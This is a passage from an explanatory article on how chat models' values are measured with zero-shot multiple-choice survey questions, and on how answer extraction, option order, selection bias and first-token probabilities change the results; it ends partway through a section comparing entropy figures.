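# Zero-shot multiple-choice value questions for chat models, and how answer extraction changes the result

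## What is measured when a chat model answers a value question

Chat models such as ChatGPT answer questions about abortion, immigration, punishment and family life, and researchers want to know which values the answers express. A common method, borrowed from opinion polling, is to give the model a survey question or moral dilemma with a fixed list of choices and no worked examples, then record its choice. From the answers to hundreds of questions, researchers might conclude that a model leans to the political left, or that its answers are closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

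A chat model replies in free text, so a rule, program or second model must match each reply to one of the choices. This step, called answer extraction, can change the result even when the model stays the same.

In this literature, a value question is any question about what is right, important or preferable, and it has no answer key. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and treats all three together, with opinions as more topical and values as more stable.

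### From probabilities to a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, which is called the token's next-token probability. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. If a model gives the option label "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, greedy decoding returns A every time, while sampling from those probabilities returns B in about four runs out of ten.

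A base model has learned only to continue text, and may follow a survey question with another survey question. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and converse, often using human ratings of its replies. That training also changes the form of its answers. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chat model may start with "Sure" or decline to answer instead of immediately giving a letter.

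A few-shot prompt puts one or more answered questions before the question of interest. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, the question and its choices, and Ma and colleagues found it in most of the work they surveyed. It is preferable for value questions because an example needs an answer, and there is no correct one to show. Even an example with no real content can affect the result. Wang and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat, an open model from 2023, a dummy question whose choices were "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3" and whose answer was "C", followed by real opinion questions with their choices shuffled. Among the option labels, C had the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to start with a single letter.

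### Why a missing answer key matters

Researchers borrowed the multiple-choice format from knowledge tests, where every question has an answer key. Suppose an extractor simply takes the first capital letter standing alone in a reply. Asked to name the largest planet, a model writes "A classic question. The answer is C, Jupiter", and the extractor records A. This is marked wrong and lowers the score, so anyone who checks the wrong answers can find the fault, although some misreadings will match the key by luck. Asked about the death penalty, the same model writes "A difficult question. I would choose C, disagree". The extractor again records A, which here stands for "strongly agree". Value questions have no answer key, so the misreading isn't marked as an error and enters the results as the model's opinion.

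Wang and colleagues tested both knowledge and opinion questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style knowledge questions, Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0% when they took its answers from the written replies and 34.9% when they took the most probable first label. They could measure this gap because MMLU has an answer key. Scoring against the key also revealed that the model declined every question in the section on moral scenarios, and so failed that section outright when the written replies counted. The two methods also gave different results for the same model on opinion questions, but these have no answer key, so accuracy could not show which method was better. People had to read and label the replies to check what they meant.

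Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) reason in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that when a question has no correct response, any response encodes an opinion, even a refusal. If so, an extractor that turns a refusal into "agree" replaces one opinion with another.

### Where the questions come from

Most of the questions come from questionnaires written for people. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew Research Center polls of Americans, and compared the distribution of a model's answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in Pew's cross-national polls and 353 in the World Values Survey, and compared one model's answers with the averaged answers of each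 country.

The World Values Survey is an academic study of social, political, religious and cultural values. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the survey's human answer distributions as the ground truth for measuring how well models represent groups such as Germans or political conservatives.

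Other instruments use a scoring key instead of a reference population. The key assigns points to answers but does not mark any of them as correct. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire converts answers into scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which a researcher can compare with the scores of other models or of people. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), the Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, with four degrees of agreement and no neutral option, and a weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic and a social axis.

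The remaining source of questions is purpose-written dilemmas. MoralChoice, introduced by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, contains 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them, one action is clearly preferable, so a model's answers can be compared with common sense. In the other 680, neither action is clearly preferable, so models are compared with each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses MoralChoice to measure how similar two models are by how often they choose the same action.

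These measures differ in how easily they reveal a faulty extractor. A weighted sum gives a position for any full set of answers, so even random answers to the Political Compass would produce coordinates. Comparison with a poll gives a little more protection, because a distribution unlike that of any human group is a reason to check the result. The clear-cut MoralChoice scenarios come closest to having an answer key. In one, a driver approaching a pedestrian can wait or can accelerate and hit the pedestrian. A report that a model prefers to accelerate is a reason to inspect the extractor before drawing conclusions about the model. The extractor may not be at fault, though, since Scherrer and colleagues found models that wavered on clear-cut scenarios, some of them because of how the question was worded.

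Durmus and colleagues concede that their source surveys were not designed with language models in mind, which limits construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

### Four steps behind one number

The measured value, the number or distribution that a study reports at the end, is the output of four steps:

1. **Prompt:** the researcher words the instruction, the question and the choices.
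2. **Response:** the model returns text, or the researcher reads off its token probabilities.
3. **Extraction:** a procedure maps the response to one of the choices or to "no answer".
4. **Scoring:** a formula turns the extracted answers into the reported result.

Ma and colleagues divide the work in much the same way, into input, model, output and evaluation.

One question from GlobalOpinionQA shows the steps at work. Durmus and colleagues prompted their model to say whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. As the response they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so extraction meant reading those probabilities off. "A strong economy" received 1.35%. The share of people who chose it was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. To score a model $m$ against a country $c$, they computed a similarity for each question $q$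 and averaged over all $n$ questions:

$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \mathrm{Sim}\big(P_m(O_q \mid q),\, P_c(O_q \mid q)\big)$$

Here $O_q$ is the set of options, $P_m$ and $P_c$ are the model's and the country's distributions over it, and Sim is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions. In this case, the measured value is the model's similarity to a country, computed from probabilities rather than written replies.

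Scherrer and colleagues start from a different quantity. They define the likelihood that a model prefers action $a$ in scenario $x$ as the total probability of every reply that expresses that preference:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

where $s$ is a sequence of tokens and $c(a)$ is the set of all sequences that mean "I would do $a$". Nobody can list that set, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. The researchers therefore sampled replies, mapped each one to an action with a fixed set of rules, and counted. The extractor here does more than tidy up the data. It stands in for $c(a)$, which is part of the definition of the thing they set out to measure.

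What is measured also depends on how the question is asked. Scherrer and colleagues averaged over six forms of each question, made from three templates and two orders of the actions, and gave each form equal weight. They acknowledge that the analyst chooses the weights and that different weights could lead to a different inference.

Research groups have made different methodological decisions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tabulates 25 earlier studies. The totals below come from adding up the rows of that table.

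| Decision | What the 25 studies did |
|---|---|
| Source of questions | World Values Survey, alone or with another survey: 9; custom sets: 5; Moral Foundations Questionnaire: 3; Political Compass: 2; other instruments: 6 |
| How they obtained an answer | Sampling: 15; token probabilities: 5; greedy decoding: 3; ten most probable tokens: 1; not specified: 1 |
| Samples, where they sampled | One: 7; between 5 and 30: 4; one hundred: 4 |
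| Persona in the prompt | Yes: 9; no: 16 |
| Measure of comparison | Ten different measures across 16 studies; none listed for the other 9 |

Even this count makes the reporting look more complete than it is, because Libovický marks the decoding method with a question mark for seven of the 15 sampling studies. Röttger and colleagues found the same gap in papers that used the Political Compass, eight of 12 of which did not report their generation settings.

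The differences in the table affect what a study measures. Reading token probabilities can reveal a 60–40 split between two options. Taking one sample shows only whichever option came up, and greedy decoding gives the more probable option every time. Studies using any of these methods may describe the result as the model's view on the question. Libovický varied prompting and decoding on four models and found that such decisions changed how closely the same model appeared to match the same survey data.

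### Describing a model and simulating people

Studies that share these steps can have different aims. Some researchers want to describe the model itself, meaning the answers it gives when nobody tells it whom to speak for. Scherrer and colleagues, for example, treat models as respondents and expressly not as simulators of people. Others want to learn about people, and use the model as a cheap substitute for a human sample. Their prompts usually contain a persona, a short profile with details such as age, education or party. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces this "silicon sample" idea to Argyle and colleagues, who showed that demographic prompts can reproduce aggregate patterns in US political surveys. It also notes the reply from Bisbee and colleagues that the simulated answers can misrepresent the variation within a population.

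One GlobalOpinionQA question, whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, illustrates both aims. Given the pollsters' original wording, the model of Durmus and colleagues assigned "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, compared with about 31% of actual Russian respondents who chose that answer. The 0.8% measures the model's default answer to a user who mentions no country, while the 73.9% comes from a poor simulation of Russian opinion, so neither figure is evidence about what the other measures.

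Matching human data in one setting also does not guarantee that a model's answers will be free of systematic bias in a related one. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examine the practice of trusting a model on the basis of such a match. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. For confirmatory research, they favour methods that combine a human sample with a statistical correction of the simulated answers.

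Extraction errors are also easier to detect when the aim is to simulate human answers than when it is to describe the model. In a simulation, human answers to the same questions are the target, so an extractor that distorts the results will often worsen the fit, and a correction based on human data can reduce the error. A researcher describing the model has no such target. They can compare its answers with public opinion, but the model may really differ from the public, so neither a close match nor a wide gap shows whether the answers were extracted correctly.

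## The zero-shot prompt: instruction, question and choices

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much weight a chat model gives to obeying the law. A complete zero-shot prompt could look like this:

```
Read the question below and choose one of the options.
Start your answer with a single letter.

Question: How important is it that people obey a law they think unjust?
A. Very important
B. Fairly important
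C. Not very important
D. Not at all important

Answer:
```

The researcher scores the answers from 4 for "very important" down to 1 for "not at all important", so a higher score means more deference to the law.

In this version, the model is asked to answer with a letter, there is no neutral choice, the strongest answer is listed first, and the question is put in a separate conversation. Another researcher could reverse all of these decisions and still ask the same thing about the law, but might get a different score.

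### Where the reply begins

A chat model receives this text inside a chat template, the fixed layout of the conversations developers trained it on. The template uses special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends. The system turn holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, the user turn holds the user's message, and the assistant turn holds the model's reply. For the law question, the software first writes a system turn, if the researcher wants one. It then writes a marker that opens the user turn, the whole prompt from "Read the question" to "Answer:", a marker that closes the user turn, and a marker that opens the assistant turn. The input ends there, so the model's next token is the first token of its reply.

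The closing "Answer:" is carried over from work with base models. A base model's prompt isn't divided into turns, so the text breaks off at "Answer:" and a letter is the obvious continuation. In a chat template, "Answer:" is part of the user's finished message, and the assistant's reply begins a new turn. Wang and colleagues print one reply, to a question about American colleges, that opens with "Sure!" and a clause of preamble before giving C, although the prompt had asked for only a single letter.

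A researcher can avoid the preamble by writing the start of the assistant's turn. Durmus and colleagues used a prompt that does this, and Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tried it again in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. In that prompt, the assistant's turn already contains an unfinished sentence ending in "my answer would be", and the model only has to supply the next token. That token will usually be a label, but the researcher's wording has already committed the model to choosing.

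The system prompt can also affect the answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed one asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a single letter. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable first tokens, and without the system prompt these contained no option label for most questions. A system prompt unrelated to the survey can shift the result too. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two sides of a value trade-off, with and without a generic system prompt of the kind used for agents. Adding it changed the probability of choosing a given side by 0.17 on average for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet. Anyone who queries a model through a company's own app or client is therefore measuring the model together with a system prompt they may be unable to read.

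Many recent models generate reasoning before they reply. Won and colleagues found that one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, returned an empty reply when it had no token budget for reasoning.

### How strictly to ask for a letter

Wang and colleagues compared three plain instructions. The loosest asks the model to select one of the listed options, the next also asks for only a single letter, and the strictest tells the model to start its answer with a single letter. Stricter wording generally produced fewer refusals, and in five of the six models it brought the first-token answer closer to the written one. For the law question, a strict instruction makes the model more likely to reply only "B", without adding that the answer depends on the law.

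A model told to reply with only a letter may also answer without reasoning first. Won and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 single-letter prompts based on dilemmas they had written in Korean, with reasoning enabled at maximum effort. The model reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts, and on 150 of 717 when they repeated the run eight days later. With the same dilemmas in English, it reasoned on 562 of 720. Longer prompts can't explain the increase, because the English prompts were shorter, but translation changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of language. A researcher who translates the law question for a cross-national comparison could therefore be comparing reasoned answers in one language with unreasoned ones in another.

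Instructions with the same meaning can also produce different results. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for tasks in MMLU and another benchmark, BIG-bench Lite. The students' instructions were valid, but average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with them than with instructions used in the models' training, depending on the model. In one test, models did better with familiar instructions that were wrong for the task than with correct but unfamiliar ones. These were early instruction-tuned models with at most 13 billion parameters (learned numerical weights), so the size of the drop is mainly of historical interest. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found that, for most of the 13 small open models they tested, changing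 the instruction or the option labels shifted answers to personality questionnaires more than paraphrasing the questions did.

Keeping the wording that human respondents saw and adding as little as possible can limit these decisions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) does this in an experiment where people and models rate short descriptions of situations. The model prompt adds only an instruction to respond with just the number. Even so, base models gave significantly more invalid responses than instruction-tuned ones, and some replies could not be mapped to a number without too much interpretation.

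### Which choices to offer

The law question has no midpoint, so a mixed view has to be recorded as "fairly" or "not very important". A fifth choice, "neither important nor unimportant", would allow a neutral answer but would also lead to more evasive answers. Scores would then run from 5 to 1, with a middle of 3 instead of 2.5, so a researcher would have to rescale the results before comparing the two versions.

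Offering "Refused" as a choice raises a different problem, because it has no place on the scale from 4 to 1. Santurkar and colleagues left it out when they read the model's answer from its token probabilities, whereas Wang and colleagues included it and shuffled it among the other choices. Even with "Refused" available, models sometimes refused without choosing it. A model chose "Refused" "to maintain impartiality" when asked how much confidence it had in Emmanuel Macron, but a model asked for its opinion of the European Union responded that it had no personal opinions and picked nothing. Wang and colleagues counted both replies as refusals, though the second would have counted as missing data if they had recorded only the chosen letters.

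### One question per conversation, or many

People usually answer a questionnaire from beginning to end, and their earlier answers can influence later ones. A researcher can reproduce this by asking a model all the questions in one conversation, or avoid it by starting a new conversation for each.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* compares personality scores from prompts with one question and prompts with ten. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. All the models showed it, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and the gap between the two conditions was wider in larger and more recent models. Ten questions about law, honesty and duty probably look more like a test of character than one question about obeying the law does.

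Researchers studying the effect of question order need to control the earlier answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does this by inserting a prewritten first answer into the conversation, as an assistant turn containing only the option label, and then asking the second question. It runs one branch for each possible first answer, asks the pair of questions in both orders, and swaps which answer has the label A. This separates the effect of having answered an earlier question from the effect of a particular answer or label.

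Asking the law question in a new conversation is the simpler way to measure the model's default answer, because the prompt is the only thing in the context that can affect it. This makes the comparison with human data less exact, because the survey respondents answered many other questions first.

### Why a formatted example is risky

An example that only shows the format still has to contain an answer, and the dummy example ending in "C" shifted Llama2-70b-Chat's most probable label towards C. Wang and colleagues found that the model's written answers to the same prompts were more evenly spread, so the example mainly affected the first-token probabilities. When they replaced the "C" with "A/B/C", a variant that Santurkar and colleagues had also used, both the first-token and written answers shifted towards A and B. If the researcher put the example ending in "C" before the law question,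 a model that copied the C would get a score of 2, or "not very important".

Adding more examples gives the model more of a pattern to copy, as Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) show in *ABCD*. They built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random-word options, and marked one option correct at random. Nobody can know the answers, so accuracy should be about 25%. They tested 13 open models with five answered examples before each question, and in most runs they put the correct option in the same position in the examples and the test question. Some models had a median accuracy above 95%, and no model averaged below 40%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred to the example answers in its reasoning, while Qwen3-8B benefited from them without mentioning them.

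An accuracy of 95% on NonsenseQA is absurd, so the researchers could see at once that something other than knowledge was responsible. If a model copied the pattern of its examples on a value survey, the problem would be harder to notice, because its answers would look like firm, consistent opinions.

### Selection bias and counterbalancing

Even without an example, models can favour a label or position regardless of which choice appears there. This is called selection bias. In the extreme case, a model answers A to every question. On the law question, this model scores 4 with the choices in their original order, which looks like strong deference to the law, but would score 1 if the choices ran from "not at all" to "very important".

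The usual remedy, borrowed from survey research, is counterbalancing. The researcher shows the choices in several orders, so that each choice stands in each position equally often, and averages the results. Four choices have 24 possible orders. A cheaper version rotates them, which takes only four prompts. Here the model that always picks A stands beside one that really considers obedience fairly important:

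| Choices at A, B, C, D | Model that always picks A | Model that always picks "fairly important" |
|---|---|---|
| Very, fairly, not very, not at all | A, score 4 | B, score 3 |
| Fairly, not very, not at all, very | A, score 3 | A, score 3 |
| Not very, not at all, very, fairly | A, score 2 | D, score 3 |
| Not at all, very, fairly, not very | A, score 1 | C, score 3 |
| Mean score | 2.5 | 3 |

A model that always picks the same letter would average 2.5 across the answer orders, even with all 24 orders, because 2.5 is the average of the numbers from 1 to 4. This score could be mistaken for a moderate opinion because it lies midway between "fairly" and "not very" important.

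Real models are more likely to answer by letter some of the time. Suppose a model does so in a share $\lambda$ of its answers and otherwise gives answers with an average score of $\mu$. Its counterbalanced score is

$$\bar{s} = (1-\lambda)\,\mu + 2.5\,\lambda$$

If a model always chooses "very important" ($\mu = 4$) when it answers by content, but answers by letter 60% of the time, it scores 3.1, close to "fairly important". Counterbalancing stops the letter bias from favouring any particular choice, but the score still moves towards the middle of the scale.

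Rotation also breaks up the scale. In three of the four rows above, the choices no longer run from one end to the other, which no questionnaire designer would accept in a survey of people. Some researchers therefore use only the original order and its reverse. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* does this, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the scale for half of its samples. *Stance Drift* (2026) keeps the customary positive-to-negative order in its main analysis, arguing that the effects of order are part of real communication, and uses the reverse as a check. Two orders are enough to bring the average score of the model that always picks A to 2.5, but they leave the middle choices in the middle, so they cannot detect a preference for the ends of the list.

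### The evidence from 43 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much of the apparent variation between models comes from selection bias. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as sex, education and employment. For each question they read off the probabilities of the option labels and rescaled them to add up to one. They repeated this for all orders of the choices, with a limit of 5,000 orders for questions with more than six choices and 50 for OpenAI's models. They defined A-bias for a question with $k$ choices as

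$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of the label A over the different orders. For a model with no selection bias the value is zero. For one that always picks A from four choices it is 0.75. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

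When the researchers averaged over the orders, the base models gave each choice about the same probability, whatever the question. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models split about evenly on both questions. The instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4, the model most similar to the census data, was closer to the census than to an even split across the choices on only six of the 25 questions.

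This affects comparisons with public opinion based on OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. A model with nearly uniform answers will look most similar to the most evenly divided group. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic, and that models poorly reflected the views of people who were over 65 or widowed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, within their categories, the first groups' answers in those polls were the closest to uniform and the second groups' were the furthest from it. The human data alone could therefore have produced the ranking.

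One obvious objection to using census questions is that a model has no sex or employment status, so it may have no basis for preferring one answer, whereas its training could well make it favour obeying the law. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on the Pew and World Values Survey questions, though they left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. They again found that models were more similar to groups whose answers were more evenly spread. All their main results are also based on first-token probabilities, which may not match what a chat model writes.

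### Is it the letter or the position?

In the always-A example, A is also the first choice, so the model could be following either the letter or the position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two by shuffling labels and positions independently on a set of open models. They found both kinds of bias on most questions, but label bias was more common and persisted in larger models, while position bias weakened with size. They suspected that models favour "A" because it is so often the first word of an English sentence. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", an even more common opening word, small models favoured I. Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S, N and L, reduced label bias somewhat, but position bias then increased. Unlike people, who often favour the first choices they read, these models favoured A even when it was not first. The researchers cite concurrent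 work by Tjuatja and colleagues, who also found that models' response biases on survey questions are generally unlike those of people.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, reached a partly different result. They put World Values Survey questions to nine models, changing the wording and answer options in ten ways. All the models favoured the last option, to varying degrees. They conclude that the models' biases partly match human ones. Larger models were generally more robust, but all remained sensitive to paraphrasing. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this dispute in preparing a benchmark of cultural values, considers the size of the bias well established but its direction unresolved. It adds that telling a model the options are in random order does not eliminate the bias. For models that return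 only text, it regards reordering the options as the only workable remedy.

Numeric labels can also be ambiguous, because numbers already have an order and a size. If "very important" is option 1 but scores 4 points, a reply of "4" could be the label for "not at all important" or a high rating. An extractor will treat it as the label. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reverses a scale by keeping the numbers in place and reversing the order of their meanings, which at least makes it possible to tell a preference for a number from a preference for a meaning.

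A prompt can also leave out the labels altogether. Nowak and colleagues put the same dash in front of every option, asked the model to write out its chosen answer in full, and used a small language model to match the reply to the option closest in meaning. On NonsenseQA, each model's median accuracy fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several models were then close to the 25% expected by chance, while some were still at around 50%. On real knowledge benchmarks, this method reduced the variation in accuracy between option orders to about a third, with little loss of accuracy.

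These tests used examples in the prompt and questions with an answer key, so they do not show how well the method works on zero-shot value questions. Position bias can remain even when the choices have no labels. Matching by meaning is also harder when the options mean nearly the same thing, like "very important" and "fairly important", than when they are as different as "Arms" and a random phrase. For the law question, it would be safer to ask for the exact wording of the choice and accept only an exact match.

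### Whether newer models still have the problem

Several recent results suggest that option order matters less than it did. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models give way to users, had models answer each item 33 times, 21 with the options in one order and 12 with the order flipped. The first option gained only 2.1 percentage points, and all 33 answers were the same for 82.7% of model-item pairs. Reversing the scale in *Stance Drift* changed the main result only from 0.570 to 0.584. By contrast, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found an average difference of about 0.20 between the two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. That study used Phi-3-mini and suggests the model's small size as one reason for the strong effect.

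The average effect of option order can be small even when the effect in one model is large. In the follow-up questions of *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 20 of 90 combinations showed a clear effect of option order, and most of these came from gpt-5-mini. It favoured the first option by 15.8 points when asked to restate its view openly and the last by 23.3 points when asked for a yes or no, so no single correction for position could have fixed both.

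Won and colleagues found actual cases that resemble the model that always picks A. They asked nine models for 40 answers to each of their 18 dilemmas, half with the labels swapped, and measured how firmly each model chose:

$$\text{extremity} = \text{mean over dilemmas of } 2\,\lvert P(v_1) - 0.5 \rvert$$

Here $v_1$ is one of the two sides and $P(v_1)$ is the share of answers that favour it. The index is 1 for a model that takes the same side every time and 0 for one that splits its answers equally. On one dilemma, Opus 4.8 answered B 20 times out of 20 in both orders, so $P(v_1)$ was 0.50, the value expected of a model with no preference.

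The researchers therefore also counted how often a model's majority letter stayed the same after the swap, which they call position-lock. When they reached Opus through Anthropic's subscription client, it was locked on 61% of the dilemmas and had an extremity of 0.34. Through the developer interface, lock fell to 39% and extremity rose to 0.66. Enabling reasoning lowered lock further, to 22%, but left extremity almost unchanged at 0.64. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on every dilemma with a restricted token budget and on 22% with reasoning enabled, and its extremity rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Someone who saw only each model's first results would have described both models as having weak or balanced values.

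Extremity and lock were almost perfectly correlated across the nine models, but Won and colleagues rightly give this little weight, because a locked dilemma has an extremity near zero by construction. The repeated measurements are stronger evidence, though they do not establish the models' true values, and the researchers do not claim that they do. Some lock will occur by chance. The researchers estimate that a model with no preference would keep the same majority letter on about 34% of dilemmas, and the 50% they measured for Sonnet 5 was not clearly above that.

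They advise publishing the position-lock figure beside the score and not interpreting a middling score until lock has been ruled out. For the law question, this means keeping the four rotated answers, not just their mean. The model is following the content if it picks the same choice each time and the letter changes with the order. If the letter stays the same throughout, the mean of 2.5 should not be reported as an opinion.

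The result of this check can depend on how the researcher reads the answer. Wang and colleagues asked each model the same opinion questions in ten shuffled orders and measured how much its answers varied by their entropy, which is zero when all ten agree. Under the loosest instruction, Llama2-7b-Chat's answers had an entropy of 1.19 when they took the most probable first label as the answer, and 0.41 when they used what the model wrote.

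## Reading the answer from the first token's probabilities

The two entropy figures for Llama2-7b-Chat differ because the researchers read the same model in two ways. One of them, the first-token readout, needs no written reply. The software runs the model once on the prompt, stops before picking a token, and looks up how probable each option label is as the first token of the reply. It then divides each label's probability by the sum for all the labels:

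$$\hat{P}(o_i \mid q) = \frac{p(\ell_i \mid q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p(\ell_j \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_i$ is one of its $k$ choices, $\ell_i$ is the label of that choice, and $p(\ell_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the reply starts with that label. Some researchers take the labels' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and convert only those into probabilities, which gives the same result.

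The researcher can report the choice with the largest share of the probability, the whole distribution, or an average. *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (2024) uses an average for questions from the World Values Survey. It gives each answer a score from −1 to 1, for example −1 for "never justifiable" and 1 for "justifiable", and averages the scores, weighting each by its answer's share of the probability.

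This method takes little compute and doesn't require extracting an answer from generated text. It also gives a full distribution over the answers in one run, whereas a researcher studying people has to ask someone the same question many times to estimate how often they would choose each answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) still describes it as the standard protocol for benchmarks such as MMLU.

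Looking up the probability of an answer letter can also go wrong, because language models treat "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens, and some models put more probability on the version with the space. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that switching between the two versions could change the answer to more than half of the questions, and they counted both versions.

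### From base models to chat models

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains why first-token readout made sense for the models researchers first used it on. Early classifiers such as BERT had an output layer that assigned probabilities only to the permitted answers. Later models such as T5 were trained on many question formats and were good at producing a label. Base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their generated text was often impossible to interpret, so ranking the labels by probability was the practical way to get an answer.

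A chat model can answer in words, and it may not start with a label. Suppose a chat model receives the question about obeying an unjust law and has these probabilities for its first token:

| First token | Probability | Share among the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | not counted |
| A (very important) | 0.02 | 20% |
| B (fairly important) | 0.01 | 10% |
| C (not very important) | 0.05 | 50% |
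| D (not at all important) | 0.02 | 20% |

The first-token readout puts C at 50%. With greedy decoding, the model writes "Sure! I would choose B, fairly important." On the scale from 4 to 1, the first-token answer scores 2 and the written answer scores 3.

The 50% covers only the one in ten replies that open with a label, half of which would open with C. It leaves out the nine in ten that open with "Sure". Scherrer and colleagues defined a model's preference as the total probability of every reply that expresses it. If 80% of the replies beginning with "Sure" went on to choose B, those replies alone would give B a probability of 72% under that definition, compared with 10% in the first-token readout.

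Dividing by the sum hides this problem, because the shares add up to 100% whether the labels' total probability was 0.10 or 0.99. Researchers should therefore report the sum too. They can also check how often the most probable first token is a label. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that it was a label on 85.9% of MMLU questions for Qwen-2-7B but only 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the invented example is not extreme.

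The small probabilities left on the labels are still informative. When Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer labels, Llama-3.1-8B got 63.1% of the MMLU questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Value questions have no answer key, however, so nobody can check in this way whether the low-probability labels indicate the answer the model would have written.

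A label can also come first without being the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". To detect this, Cappelletti and colleagues count the different tokens that follow a valid first label, then divide by the percentage of questions with a valid first label. If the label is an answer, nearly every reply should continue the same way, such as with a full stop. The resulting index was 0.30 for Qwen-2-7B and 7.86 for Phi-4-14B. It needs no answer key, so it would work just as well on a value survey.

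### How often the two readings disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch rate on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, leaving out those about respondents' personal circumstances. They tested six chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Each model received every question in the ten orders, under the three plain instructions and the one with the formatted example. For the text answer, they used greedy decoding and matched the replies to the choices with a classifier they had trained on hand-labelled responses.

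Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for the smallest, Llama2-7b-Chat, to 13.3% for the largest. On about two questions in three, a study based on first tokens would have recorded a different answer for Llama2-7b-Chat from the one a user would read. The Mistral models generally had lower mismatch rates.

Refusals explain much of this mismatch. Llama2-7b-Chat refused up to 51.4% of the questions, while the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. The first-token readout always returns one of the labels, so when a model writes that it has no personal opinions, the two answers agree only if the most probable label is the one for "Refused". Even if every refusal by Llama2-7b-Chat had produced a mismatch, about 15 of the 66 percentage points would remain unexplained. In those cases, the written reply mostly named a choice whose label was not the most probable first token.

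Text and first-token answers can produce similar total scores even when many individual answers differ. On MMLU, Mixtral had a mismatch rate of 9.0%, but its accuracy was 66.3% from text and 65.9% from first tokens because the disagreements nearly cancelled out. Average value scores could likewise agree while the answers on particular topics were wrong.

### Is the written answer more consistent?

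Wang and colleagues also argue for the written answer on the ground that it changes less when the choices move. These are their entropy figures for all six models:

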